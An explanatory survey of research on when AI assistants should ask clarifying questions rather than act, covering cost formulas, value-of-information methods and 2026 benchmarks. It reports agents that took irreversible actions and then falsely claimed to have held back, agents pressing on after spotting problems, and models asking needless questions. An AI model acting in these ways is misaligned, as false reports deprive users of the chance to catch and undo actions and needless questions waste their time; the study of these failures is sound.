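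The tau2-bench results don't strictly compare the two channels. FABLE received the initial preference during set-up without choosing to ask for it, and the later feedback was a calculated score, not a correction from the customer. The frozen version also lacked the feature that writes well-supported preferences into the assistant's own instructions. When Jin and colleagues removed only that feature and let FABLE keep learning, its style score was 0.69, about the same as the frozen version's. Learning from scores may therefore have helped only when the assistant could read what FABLE had learned.

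### Benchmarks that vary the memory

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested many language models as assistants for deliveries, local services and travel. Its 56 simulated users have more than 2,000 preferences in total. Between tasks, the assistant sees new conversations and records of what the user browsed, ordered or reviewed. Some of these records show that a preference has appeared, disappeared or changed, while others are irrelevant.

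In the experiments, the assistant either sees all of this history, keeps its own notes and rewrites them as new records arrive, or searches a store of past records. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, completed 50.3% of tasks with the full history, 45.4% with its own notes and 43.0% with the searchable store. Some weaker models did better with notes than with the full history, perhaps because long histories were harder for them to use.

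These comparisons test different memory designs. All three versions can learn from new records and ask the user questions, so the comparisons don't show the effect of removing either ability. The records also differ from corrections because most show what the user did elsewhere, not how the user reacted to the assistant's last action.

Chen and colleagues report separate scores for tasks in which the assistant lacks a necessary fact and must ask the user or look it up. Claude models averaged 27.4% on these tasks and 46.0% on the other personalized tasks, while DeepSeek models averaged 27.8% and 44.1%. The assistants often went ahead without the missing fact. Tasks with a missing fact are harder, but the gap doesn't measure how much asking helps, because the two groups contain different tasks and the assistant can sometimes find the fact without asking.

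*VitaBench 2.0* includes a control that PAHF's experiments lacked, in which Chen and colleagues gave the models each user's true preferences. Scores rose, but DeepSeek models still averaged only 52.7% and Claude models 51.2%. On these tasks, then, an assistant that had learned a user's preferences perfectly through questions and corrections would still fail almost half the time.

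## When is a question cheaper than the risk of a mistake?

None of these designs fully settles when a question is worth asking. PAHF gives questions no penalty, FABLE gives every question the same penalty, and CAPTURE's threshold for asking does not depend on what is at stake. An assistant could instead compare the trouble a question causes with the harm it might prevent.

In the simplest case, a question costs c_q and the answer removes all doubt. The assistant's best guess is wrong with probability p, and a mistake costs c_e, including the effort of correcting it. Acting on the guess costs p·c_e on average, so the assistant should ask when

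c_q < p·c_e

The assistant should ask when p, the chance that its guess is wrong, is greater than c_q/c_e, where c_q is how bad a question is and c_e is how bad a mistake is. If Kate finds a wrong drink four times as annoying as a question, the assistant should ask whenever its guess has more than a one in four chance of being wrong. If a mistake would be a thousand times as bad as a question, it should ask even when it is 99.8% sure. If a question would be nearly as bad as a mistake, it should act even when it is very unsure.

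### Doing nothing, asking or acting

Software designers had to choose between asking and acting long before language models. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz described LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook. ("Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the software can start an action.) LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability, g, that the user would want to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

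Horvitz gave each option two utilities, which are scores for how good the outcome is: one if the user wants help and one if not. The expected utility of an option is

EU(option) = g·u(option, wanted) + (1 − g)·u(option, unwanted)

and the software picks the option with the highest total. These invented scores show how it works:

| Option | User wants help | User doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |
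| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Act | 1 | 0 |

Doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.8g, asking is worth 0.8 + 0.1g, and acting is worth g. Doing nothing is therefore best when g is below about 22%, asking is best between about 22% and about 89%, and acting is best above that.

Horvitz noted that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. Making the calendar easy to dismiss lowers it. If this raised the score for an unwanted action from 0 to 0.6, the threshold would fall from 89% to 67%.

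Besides asking questions, LookOut recorded whether users opened their calendars after reading a message. It used those records to improve its estimates.

### What an answer is worth

Answers can also be wrong. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that Kate wants tea and a 30% chance that she wants coffee. If her answers are wrong 10% of the time, following them raises its chance of success from 70% to 90%. If they are wrong 30% of the time, following them works no better than always bringing tea, so the question is worthless. With two options and an error rate of ε, the assistant should ask when

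c_q < (p − ε)·c_e

This is the rule from *CAPTURE*'s analysis with the cost of a mistake written out.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a more general version to language-model agents. Let b(θ) be the probability the agent assigns to each possible intention θ, and U(θ, a) the value of action *a* if the user has that intention. The value of acting now is that of the best available action:

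V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ)·U(θ, a)

An answer *y* would change the agent's probabilities to b_y. The *value of information* of a question *q* is the expected improvement:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q)·V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent calculates this for each question it might ask and subtracts a penalty for asking. It then asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive. A language model estimates the probabilities by simulating how users with different intentions would reply.

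By this measure, an answer has value only if it could change what the agent does. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which the agent plans a candy recipe using some outdated prices. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so the agent gains nothing by asking about it. The true price of maltose does change the best recipe, so it is worth asking about.

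An agent that asks simply to reduce its uncertainty will also ask questions whose answers make no difference to what it does. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant called REVOIR, which instead chooses questions by their value. On ambiguous factual questions, with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, two versions that aimed to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. On a set of cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied about half of the user's preferences, much the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions.

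Dong and colleagues tested whether their agent responds to the stakes. The agent earned 1 point for naming the right animal in a guessing game and 10 points for a correct medical diagnosis. It lost 0.05 points for each question it asked in either task. In the medical task, it kept asking questions for several rounds after a fixed confidence threshold would have stopped it.

They also varied the penalty for asking a question, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "best alternative" in each row is the simpler strategy that scored highest at that penalty, after they tried nine settings.

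| Cost per question | Value-of-information agent | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asks) |

The agent did better when the penalty for asking was low than when it was high, and at the highest penalty it would have done better never to ask. With perfect estimates, the calculation should have led it to stop asking, so it presumably overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found that in medical diagnosis, the models' stated confidence was a poor match for how often they were right.

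Both agents also look only one question ahead, so they can ask too few questions. For example, Liam's television could be any of 16 equally likely combinations of screen and platform. One answer raises the chance of buying the right television from 1/16 to 1/4, a gain of about 0.19. If a successful purchase is worth 1 and each question carries a penalty of 0.3, an agent that looks one question ahead will not ask. But two questions would guarantee success, and their combined gain of 0.94 exceeds their combined penalty of 0.6.

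### When a correction would teach the same thing

Memory seems to be a strong reason to ask, because one answer can improve many later decisions. But a correction can teach the assistant the same fact. Let L_ask be the future benefit the assistant can expect from what an answer teaches, and L_act the future benefit it can expect from acting and seeing how the user responds. The assistant should ask when

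c_q < p·c_e + (L_ask − L_act)

If both routes lead to the same note, the last term is zero and the simple rule applies, however valuable the note is.

For example, suppose a question causes Kate 1 unit of annoyance, a wrong drink causes 3, and the assistant's guess is wrong 20% of the time. Acting causes 0.6 units on average, so it is better than asking. Now suppose that knowing her usual drink is worth 20 units over the coming months. If Kate corrects every mistake and the assistant treats her silence as approval, it will learn her usual drink whether it asks or acts, so it should still act.

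If she lets half the mistakes pass, there is a 10% chance that the assistant will take her silence as approval and keep bringing the wrong drink. That adds 2 to the expected loss from acting, bringing it to 2.6, so the assistant should ask. Future benefit is therefore a reason to ask only when the correction might not come, might be misleading or might teach less than an answer. In Tang and colleagues' study, 43% of people's replies to a wrong plan left out the fact needed to fix it.

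PAHF stores nothing after a successful guess, which makes asking more useful than it would be if PAHF recorded those guesses.

An assistant can sometimes learn more by acting first, because a correction can reveal a problem it had not thought to ask about. If the assistant asks "Tea or coffee?", Kate may say tea and mention that she wanted it without milk only when the cup arrives. People can also find it easier to recognize what they want than to describe it, especially when choosing a design or the tone of a letter.

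REVOIR takes this into account by estimating two totals:

V_act = value of acting now + expected value of acting again after a correction − cost of the correction

V_ask = expected value of acting after an answer − cost of the question and answer

REVOIR asks only if V_ask is higher. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran the factual-question test both with the assistant's first answer as final and with the user able to correct it. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections were possible. Its combined number of questions and corrections also fell, while that total rose for every other method.

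The setting suited acting first because the only harm from a wrong answer was the time it took to read and correct. The simulated user was also supposed to correct every answer that missed the point, although REVOIR still performed well in a further test with an inattentive user.

### A drink, a report and a payment

The table applies the simple rule to four situations, with all costs in minutes of Kate's time. The numbers are invented.

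| Task | Chance the guess is wrong | Cost of asking | Cost of a mistake | Expected cost of acting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink, with a fairly good note | 20% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Act |
| Drink, with no notes and three options | 67% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Ask |
| Long report for an unknown audience | 30% | 1 | 40 | 12 | Ask |
| Payment of £2,000 to one of two Sams | 1% | 0.5 | 6,000 | 60 | Ask |

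The two drinks cases differ only in how much the assistant knows. With the report, a mistake takes up a lot of Kate's time because she has to read the report, explain the problem and read a new version. For the payment, the 6,000 minutes are £2,000 converted to time at £20 an hour. The assistant is 99% sure which Sam Kate means, but it would need to be more than 99.99% sure for the expected loss from acting to be smaller than the time a question takes.

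For the report, the assistant's third choice is to write an outline first. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that Kate has a particular structure in mind that the assistant would not think to ask about. The chance of getting the audience or the structure wrong, or both, is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. Writing the full report straight away loses an average of 0.44 × 40, or 17.6 minutes. Asking about the audience first takes 1 minute but leaves the risk of a wrong structure, for an average loss of 1 + 0.2 × 40, or 9 minutes.

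If the outline takes 2 minutes to read and 1 minute to correct, and reveals both mistakes, the average is 2 + 0.44 × 1, or about 2.4 minutes. The outline takes less time on average than the question because it also reveals a preference that the question would have missed.

LookOut similarly displayed the appointment it had filled in and let the user edit it before saving. If it couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week. Horvitz recommended that software do less when it is uncertain, but do it correctly, so that users have less to undo.

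A draft or an undo button makes mistakes cheaper, provided that someone uses it in time. If the user catches a mistake with probability *s* and undoing it costs *u*, the expected cost of acting becomes

p·[s·u + (1 − s)·c_e]

An email in a drafts folder does no harm until it is sent. If Kate reads her drafts before sending them, *s* is close to 1 and the assistant can write the email without asking first. Mistakes with payments are harder to catch in time. Suppose Kate's bank lets her cancel within an hour, and she would notice 90% of wrong payments in that time and spend a minute cancelling each one. The expected time lost by acting without asking falls from 60 minutes to 6, but asking takes only half a minute. Paying first would make sense only if she caught more than 99% of wrong payments.

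A preview that waits for approval is a question that includes the assistant's best guess. If the assistant shows Kate "£2,000 to Sam Patel" and does nothing until she agrees, it interrupts her as any other question would, though agreeing to a correct guess may take less effort than typing a name.

After the £2,000 has gone, Kate can tell the assistant that it chose the wrong Sam. It can store the correction and choose correctly next time, but she can't recover the money. The assistant could have learned the same thing by asking her first, and answering would have taken her half a minute.

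### Asking in time

In a long task, an assistant also has to decide when to ask. Asking at once may trouble the user with a question the assistant would have answered itself by reading the files, but waiting may mean redoing work based on a wrong assumption.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer changes over the course of a task. They expected it to shrink as the agent commits itself:

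VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0)·(1 − C(t))

Here C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If 60% of them did, at most 40% of the answer's original value remains. The bound assumes that the agent can't undo those actions.

The experiment used 84 tasks from three benchmarks, each with some information removed from the instructions. The missing information could be the goal (what to produce), an input (such as where the data is), a constraint (such as a date range) or context. Agents ran each task with complete instructions, with the information missing throughout, or with it supplied after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions.

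The agents couldn't ask for the information. They received it in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format", so the experiment measured the effect of timing separately from the ability to ask. The experiment included more than 6,000 runs across four models.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which an agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. MCP-Atlas contains short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro contains repairs to real code.

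| Benchmark and missing information | Complete instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

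Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses value fastest, while information about inputs stays useful until about halfway through the task. The drop in the value of goal information is clearest on MCP-Atlas, where learning the goal after 10% of the task added 38 points and learning it after 30% added only 10. An agent that produces the wrong kind of file in its first few actions can reuse little of that work.

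The claim about inputs has less support. On MCP-Atlas, the benefit of learning the input fell from 13 points to 3 over the same interval, which is about as steep in proportion. Those 3 points are less than one of the 28 cases. On SWE-Bench Pro, the order is reversed. At 90% of the way through, information about the goal had kept more than half of its early benefit, while information about inputs had kept only about a third.

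The paper's abstract also claims that a clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than if it had never asked. The SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this, since even the latest answers about goals, inputs and constraints improved scores by 12 to 25 points over no answer. Late answers may still have helped because code is easy to edit. Some of these tasks also took only one action, so all five timings fell at the same moment, which would have reduced the measured difference between early and late answers.

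On MCP-Atlas, agents that received information about inputs late scored lower than agents that never received it, but late information about goals made almost no difference. Information about constraints made no difference on this benchmark, even when the agent had it from the start. The evidence on context was too limited to support a conclusion. The third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, was so hard that even fully informed agents mostly failed.

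Late answers led to extra work even when the task succeeded. When the answer came early, agents on SWE-Bench Pro took an average of 0.7 actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken, compared with 10.4 when it came near the end. Some of that extra work may have been useful exploration, so Gulati and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits on wasted actions.

The safest reading of the results is that an assistant should find out what the user wants before it produces anything, after at most a brief look at the available material. Questions about details can wait a little if the assistant might find the answers itself. The results don't cover how the timing of a question affects the user, though. Someone who has just made a request is probably still paying attention, while a question half an hour later may interrupt other work.

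### Users who differ in how much they want to be asked

So far c_q has been a fixed number, but one user may welcome a question that irritates another. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *HumanAgencyBench* that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and still prefer an immediate answer based on assumptions. LookOut handled these differences by letting users set their own utilities, or simply choose the two thresholds for asking and acting.

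Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, instead trained an agent to adapt to users' stated preferences about being asked questions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and is trained to make the high-scoring ones more likely. The agent worked on programming and research tasks with deliberately vague instructions, while a language model played users with 20 preferences. They used 12 of these preferences for training and held back the other eight for testing.

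The reward for each attempt had three parts:

R = task success + question effort + fit with the user's preference

The agent gained 0.05 if all its questions were easy, meaning that the user could answer them from the full version of the instructions. It lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require extra work, such as searching through code. It gained another 0.05 for respecting the user's preference completely, and lost points for violations:

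| The user's preference | Penalty |
|---|---|
| No questions | 1 if the agent asks anything |
| Questions only at the start | 1 if it asks later |
| At least three questions | 1 for each question short of three |
| One question at a time | 0.5 for each violation |
| Try first and ask only when stuck | 0.1 for each question without a real attempt |

The rule for when to ask uses these numbers as the penalty for each question. Since complete success is worth 1, a question that makes the user search through code is worth asking only if it raises expected success by more than 0.5. A single question to someone who wants none cancels the reward for a perfect result. Easy questions can earn a bonus, so training may encourage the agent to ask them even when it hardly needs the answers.

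In the main programming test, the agent had to find which functions in a program needed changing. When Sun and colleagues trained it with all three rewards, it scored 56.3 for accuracy and respected users' preferences 89% of the time. When they trained it only for task success, it scored 56.8 for accuracy but respected preferences only 57% of the time. Adding the other two rewards therefore barely reduced accuracy. The agent trained with all three rewards also learned to ask far more often when instructions were vague than when they were precise.

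The preference score counts only sessions in which the agent asked at least one question. If a user wants no questions, the score leaves out every session in which the agent complied and counts only violations. It therefore can't measure how well the agent learned to leave alone the users who tolerate questions least. The eight held-back preferences concern the form of a question, such as writing it in Italian or without commas, so they don't test whether the agent can adapt to an unfamiliar limit on how many questions it may ask or when.

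Sun and colleagues also had 33 people with programming experience work with the agents on real software problems. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants considered the number about right 79% of the time. They gave it an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training, although it solved about the same share of problems (71% against 70%). Some participants complained that it asked too many questions or that its questions were too general. Participants received $5 per task, so they may have been more patient than someone trying to finish their own work.

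The training penalties don't vary with the stakes, but people's tolerance for questions probably does. If Kate says "Don't ask me anything" when she is ordering drinks, she would probably still want the assistant to ask which of two Sams she means before it sends one of them £2,000. An assistant could treat her instruction as a strong preference against questions that a large enough risk can outweigh, or it could keep a short list of actions that always need confirmation, as FABLE's filter allows.

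## How well do assistants judge when to ask?

To weigh asking a question against risking a mistake, an assistant has to notice that information is missing and work out whether it matters. It can fail at either step.

An assistant can err by acting when it needed to ask. If it sends Kate's file to one of the two Sams she knows without checking which one she meant, any mistake has to be fixed through the correction channel. It can also err by asking when it could already have acted. If both Sams read the same shared inbox, it doesn't matter which one Kate meant, and the question only wastes her time.

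A test made up entirely of ambiguous requests would miss unnecessary questions, because an assistant that always asked would get full marks. Two benchmarks from 2026 therefore use pairs of similar tasks, one where the assistant should act and one where it should hold back. An assistant that always asks gets one task right in each pair but never both.

### Missing information that doesn't matter

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, use a strict test for whether a question is necessary. Let Comp(P) be all the complete preference rankings that fit what the assistant knows, and let Γ(p) be the set of acceptable actions if the true ranking is p. The actions that are acceptable whatever the truth turns out to be are

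R = ⋂ Γ(p), taken over every p in Comp(P)

If R contains any action, the assistant should take one. If R is empty but each possible ranking has an acceptable action, it should ask. If no action satisfies the user's hard requirements, such as a rent limit, learning more about the user's preferences can't help, so the assistant should propose the smallest permitted change to those requirements.

In one example, four residents are choosing among four apartments. Their rule is to pick the apartment whose worst ranking by any resident is best.

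| Resident | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | C | A | B |
| 2 | D | B | A | C |
| 3 | A | C | B | D |
| 4 | B | D | A | C |

Apartment A wins because it is the only one that nobody ranks last. Suppose the assistant is missing one of resident 1's comparisons. If it doesn't know whether resident 1 prefers A or C, it should choose A without asking, because resident 1 still ranks B last and A wins either way. If it doesn't know whether resident 1 prefers A or B, it has to ask, because B would win if resident 1 ranked A last.

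Li, Lin and colleagues compared models on 4,320 of the benchmark's tasks, which are about apartments, meeting times, sharing out objects and matching two groups of participants. Half the tasks call for action, and the rest call for a question about preferences, a question about the group's decision rule or a change to the requirements. Exact solvers determined the right decision for every task.

| Model | Wrong when it should have acted | Wrong when it should have asked or proposed a change | Both decisions in a pair right |
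|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.0% | 0.8% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 5.7% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.7% | 3.8% | 76.4% |

All three models were much more likely to ask needlessly than to fail to ask when they should have. Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, made 303 of its 321 errors on tasks where it should have acted without asking.

This is probably difficult partly because of the computation involved. A model can notice missing information without calculating anything, but to see that a question about it is unnecessary, the model has to solve the problem once for each possible preference and compare the results. Gemini got about 97% of the apartment pairs right but only 62% of the matching pairs, which take more work to solve.

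The models also did better when asked for supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. Li, Lin and colleagues tested this on half of the tasks, and the share of pairs with both decisions right rose from 85.7% to 95.2% for Astra, from 74.1% to 88.7% for Claude and from 84.4% to 94.0% for Gemini. Between about a third and three quarters of each gain came just from describing the required answer in more detail.

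The instructions had a much larger effect in another set of tasks. The two halves of each pair matched on selected surface features, so a model couldn't use those features to tell which one needed a question. Astra got both decisions right in 43.9% of the preference pairs, and in 97.8% when given a fuller description of the required answer. How often a model asks needless questions therefore depends heavily on how a developer words the task.

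The test is stricter than the cost rule because it doesn't account for how likely each preference is or how bad a mistake would be. If there were a 1% chance that Kate wanted coffee instead of tea, no drink would be acceptable in every case, so the assistant would have to ask, whereas under the cost rule it would bring the tea. Some of the "missed" questions in the benchmark might therefore be sensible to skip in everyday use. Needless questions are harder to defend because their answers can't change the action, though they might be useful later.

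### Agents that go ahead anyway

The opposite error was more common when models worked as agents. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, where agents could take actions such as sending emails, deleting files and transferring money. The tasks in each pair differ only in a detail of the request, a piece of data or a tool. The agent should complete one task and abstain from the other, either by asking for clarification or by explicitly refusing.

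The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and the average across models was 45.7%. The models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks that called for action but correctly abstained on only 59.1% of the tasks that did not.

Two of the benchmark's eight categories are about unclear requests. On average, the 17 models got both halves right in about 51% of pairs where the request lacked a necessary detail and 39% of pairs where the intended action was ambiguous. No model scored above 53.3% on the ambiguous pairs. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted every task once, so one pair changes a model's score by about three points.

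Gemini 3.1 Pro took both benchmarks and erred in opposite directions:

| Benchmark | Right when it should act | Right when it should hold back |
|---|---|---|
| *Ask, Relax, or Act?* | 88.7% | 94.3% |
| *AgentAbstain* | 90.5% | 65.4% |

The benchmarks differ in many ways, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but how the tasks are presented probably explains much of the contrast. The apartment problem lists asking as one of four possible decisions and leaves a visible gap in the rankings. An agent given a job and a set of tools gets neither cue, so it may overlook a gap that it would ask about if someone pointed it out.

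Overlooking the gap is only part of the explanation. Some problems, such as two records that disagreed, appeared only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received the result that revealed the problem and continued anyway.

The agents also showed little sign of weighing the stakes. When they should have abstained, they refused or asked 63% of the time if the task would have changed something, such as by sending an email, and 62% of the time if it only involved writing a report. By the cost rule, they should have been more careful about actions that are hard to undo.

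Liu and colleagues sorted the responses on these tasks into four groups. The agent abstained properly in 59.9% of responses and went ahead without warning in 19.7%. In another 17.8%, it held back from the critical action but didn't clearly refuse or ask. This does no direct harm, but it leaves the user without a useful explanation.

In the remaining 2.6%, the agent took the critical action and then reported that it had held back. Some agents, for example, cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Such false reports make correction less likely, because a user who believes nothing has happened has no reason to check for the action or undo it.

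Making models better at tasks won't necessarily make them better at judging when to abstain. Within each model, success on the task that called for action was associated with slightly less success on the matching task that called for abstaining, with an average correlation of −0.10. Newer Claude and Gemini models abstained more accurately than earlier ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at abstaining.

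### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

A developer could have the model state its confidence before each action and ask the user whenever the number is low. But an action can fail because the assistant misunderstood the request or because the task is hard:

P(right result) = P(right reading of the request) × P(success, given that reading)

Suppose the assistant is 99% sure it can send Kate's file but has only a 50% chance of picking the right Sam. Its chance of doing what she wants is about 50%. Now suppose she clearly asks it to repair a damaged spreadsheet, and it has a 50% chance of succeeding. Asking Kate a question would help only in the first case.

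If the assistant reports only its confidence in the action, it does even worse. It reports 99% for the email and doesn't ask, then reports 50% for the spreadsheet and asks Kate a question she can't answer. Li, Lin and colleagues give a related reason not to use confidence to decide whether to ask: a model can have low confidence in its own calculation even when the task contains everything it needs.

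Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, separates the two doubts with a change to the prompt. Before each action, the model rates its *request uncertainty*, u:

- 0 means that the request has exactly one correct reading.
- 0.5 means that it leaves open a choice on which the user probably has a preference.
- 1 means that critical details are missing.

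The model first gives the request a rating, u, so that it can spot a gap before choosing an action. It explains the rating, picks an action and then gives a separate confidence, c, that the action will make progress. If u is at or above a threshold, θ, which Matsnev normally set to 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification instead of acting. Both scores and their explanations stay in the agent's history for later steps.

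Matsnev compared this method with two baselines, in which the model gives a single confidence score with an explanation. ReAct+UE drops the score after each step, while Uncertainty-Aware Memory keeps it in the history. Both baselines could ask for clarification and were prompted to do so when a goal was ambiguous, but they had no numerical rule for when to ask.

The tests used online shopping and simulated household chores, with details removed from half the requests. A shopping request might omit the product's colour and material, and "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version. Five models attempted 100 tasks of each kind with each method.

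The table shows averages over the five models. F1 combines precision, the share of an agent's questions that came on incomplete requests, with recall, the share of incomplete requests it asked about:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Method | Shopping, F1 | Shopping, right decisions | Household, F1 | Household, right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct+UE | 0.18 | 32% | 0.39 | 58% |
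| Uncertainty-Aware Memory | 0.21 | 29% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Separate scores | 0.46 | 49% | 0.68 | 68% |

The separate scores improved F1 considerably. In the household tests, F1 was 73% higher than with ReAct+UE and 36% higher than with Uncertainty-Aware Memory. But an agent that asked about every request would have an F1 of 0.67, with perfect recall and 50% precision, while getting only half of the decisions right. The household agent got 68% right, which shows some ability to tell the two kinds of request apart, but the shopping agent did no better than chance.

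In shopping, the baselines did worse than chance: they asked more often about complete requests than about incomplete ones. Perhaps a request with more details is harder to match to a product, and the agents asked when their searches went badly. If so, they were confusing difficulty with ambiguity, which the separate scores are meant to prevent.

The extra ratings also seem to interfere with the task. Across all models and benchmarks, average task success fell from 28.6% with ReAct+UE to 27.0% with separate scores. The drop was much larger for DeepSeek-v3.2, whose success on the household tasks fell from 54.0% to 22.9%. Matsnev found that agents could spend so much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete that they gave little thought to the next action.

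A rating of 0.7 doesn't mean the same thing for every model either. With the threshold at 0.75, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 4% of the incomplete household requests, while DeepSeek-v3.2 asked on 98%, so a developer would need to set the threshold separately for each model. The ratings also aren't probabilities, so the assistant can't put them directly into the cost rule.

### Rewarding questions for useful answers

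Developers can train a model to ask clarifying questions instead of prompting it to rate its doubts. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a method that uses reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. One example is "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", asked about a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019.

The model receives a reward for a correct final answer, as in ordinary training. It also receives one for each clarifying question, based on how much the user's reply helps. A frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer, y*, with and without the reply:

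IG = log P(y* | conversation with the reply) − log P(y* | conversation without the reply)

IG stands for information gain. Suppose the frozen model gives the correct figure a probability of 0.3 before it sees the user's reply and 0.9 after the user says "2019". The gain is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, which gives a reward of 0.33. If the model had asked "Could you tell me more?" and received a reply that left the probability at 0.3, the reward would have been zero.

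The copy stays frozen so that the scoring standard doesn't change as the model learns. If the model in training scored its own questions, the same reply could earn a different reward later in training, even if it was equally useful.

Information gain can teach a model to ask better questions, but it gives no signal when the model fails to ask at all. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus or penalty based on labels that mark each question in the training data as ambiguous or clear:

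| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

Li, Wu and Meng trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an older open model. The main test had 1,952 questions about financial tables, with GPT-4o playing a user who knew what each question meant. All methods in the table below use the same base model, and the answer score measures how closely the wording matches the correct answer.

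| Method | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always asks first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to choose | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Trained on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

When prompted to choose whether to ask, the model asked more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones, as Matsnev's baselines did in shopping. Training on example conversations improved its answers, but the trained model never asked. CIGAsk trained that version further and raised the answer score by 0.214. Asking may not account for all of the gain, because the further training also rewarded correct answers directly.

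Removing information gain from the reward worsened the model's answers after it asked a clarifying question. Removing the bonus instead led the model to ask for clarification on far fewer ambiguous questions.

CIGAsk also scored higher than two earlier training methods, ACT (0.681) and SGP (0.726), but those used different base models and test procedures, so the comparison is only rough.

Even after training, most of CIGAsk's clarifying questions were probably unnecessary, because the model asked about 26% of clear requests and only about 16% of the requests in the dataset are ambiguous. In 1,000 requests, it would ask about roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about six in ten of its clarifying questions would be needless.

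Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used a similar reward for customer-service agents. A separate model reads the result of each action and decides whether to ask the customer a question. The reward for asking is how much the exchange raises the estimated probability of the customer's true goal, and not asking earns zero. Unlike in CIGAsk, the model being trained estimates these probabilities itself.

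Deng and colleagues also designed the simulated customer to give useful details only in response to specific and relevant questions. With a more generous customer, a vague question could have earned the same reward as a good one.

After training, the small model Qwen3-1.7B completed 17.8% of tasks while asking an average of 1.3 questions per task, compared with 15.4% without clarification. Before training, it asked 4.2 questions per task and completed only 14.9%. When the reward was based on the probability of the true goal after the reply, rather than on the increase in that probability, success fell to 12.8%. The gains are small, but they show that a few well-chosen questions can be more useful than a larger number of questions.

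Both methods require a known right answer during training. Developers can get one from a financial table, but for Kate's drink they would need a simulated user with fixed preferences or a record of what she wanted.

### Questions and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic found that, in real use in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more on complex tasks, but interruptions rose more slowly than questions, and Claude stopped to ask more often than users stopped it.

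Users interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from about 5% of turns at around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. They also became more likely to let it run without approving each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

Experienced Claude Code users seem to rely less on checking actions beforehand and more on stepping in during the work. The default settings require users to approve every action, so a new user can stop a mistake by refusing permission. A user who has turned approvals off has to interrupt instead.

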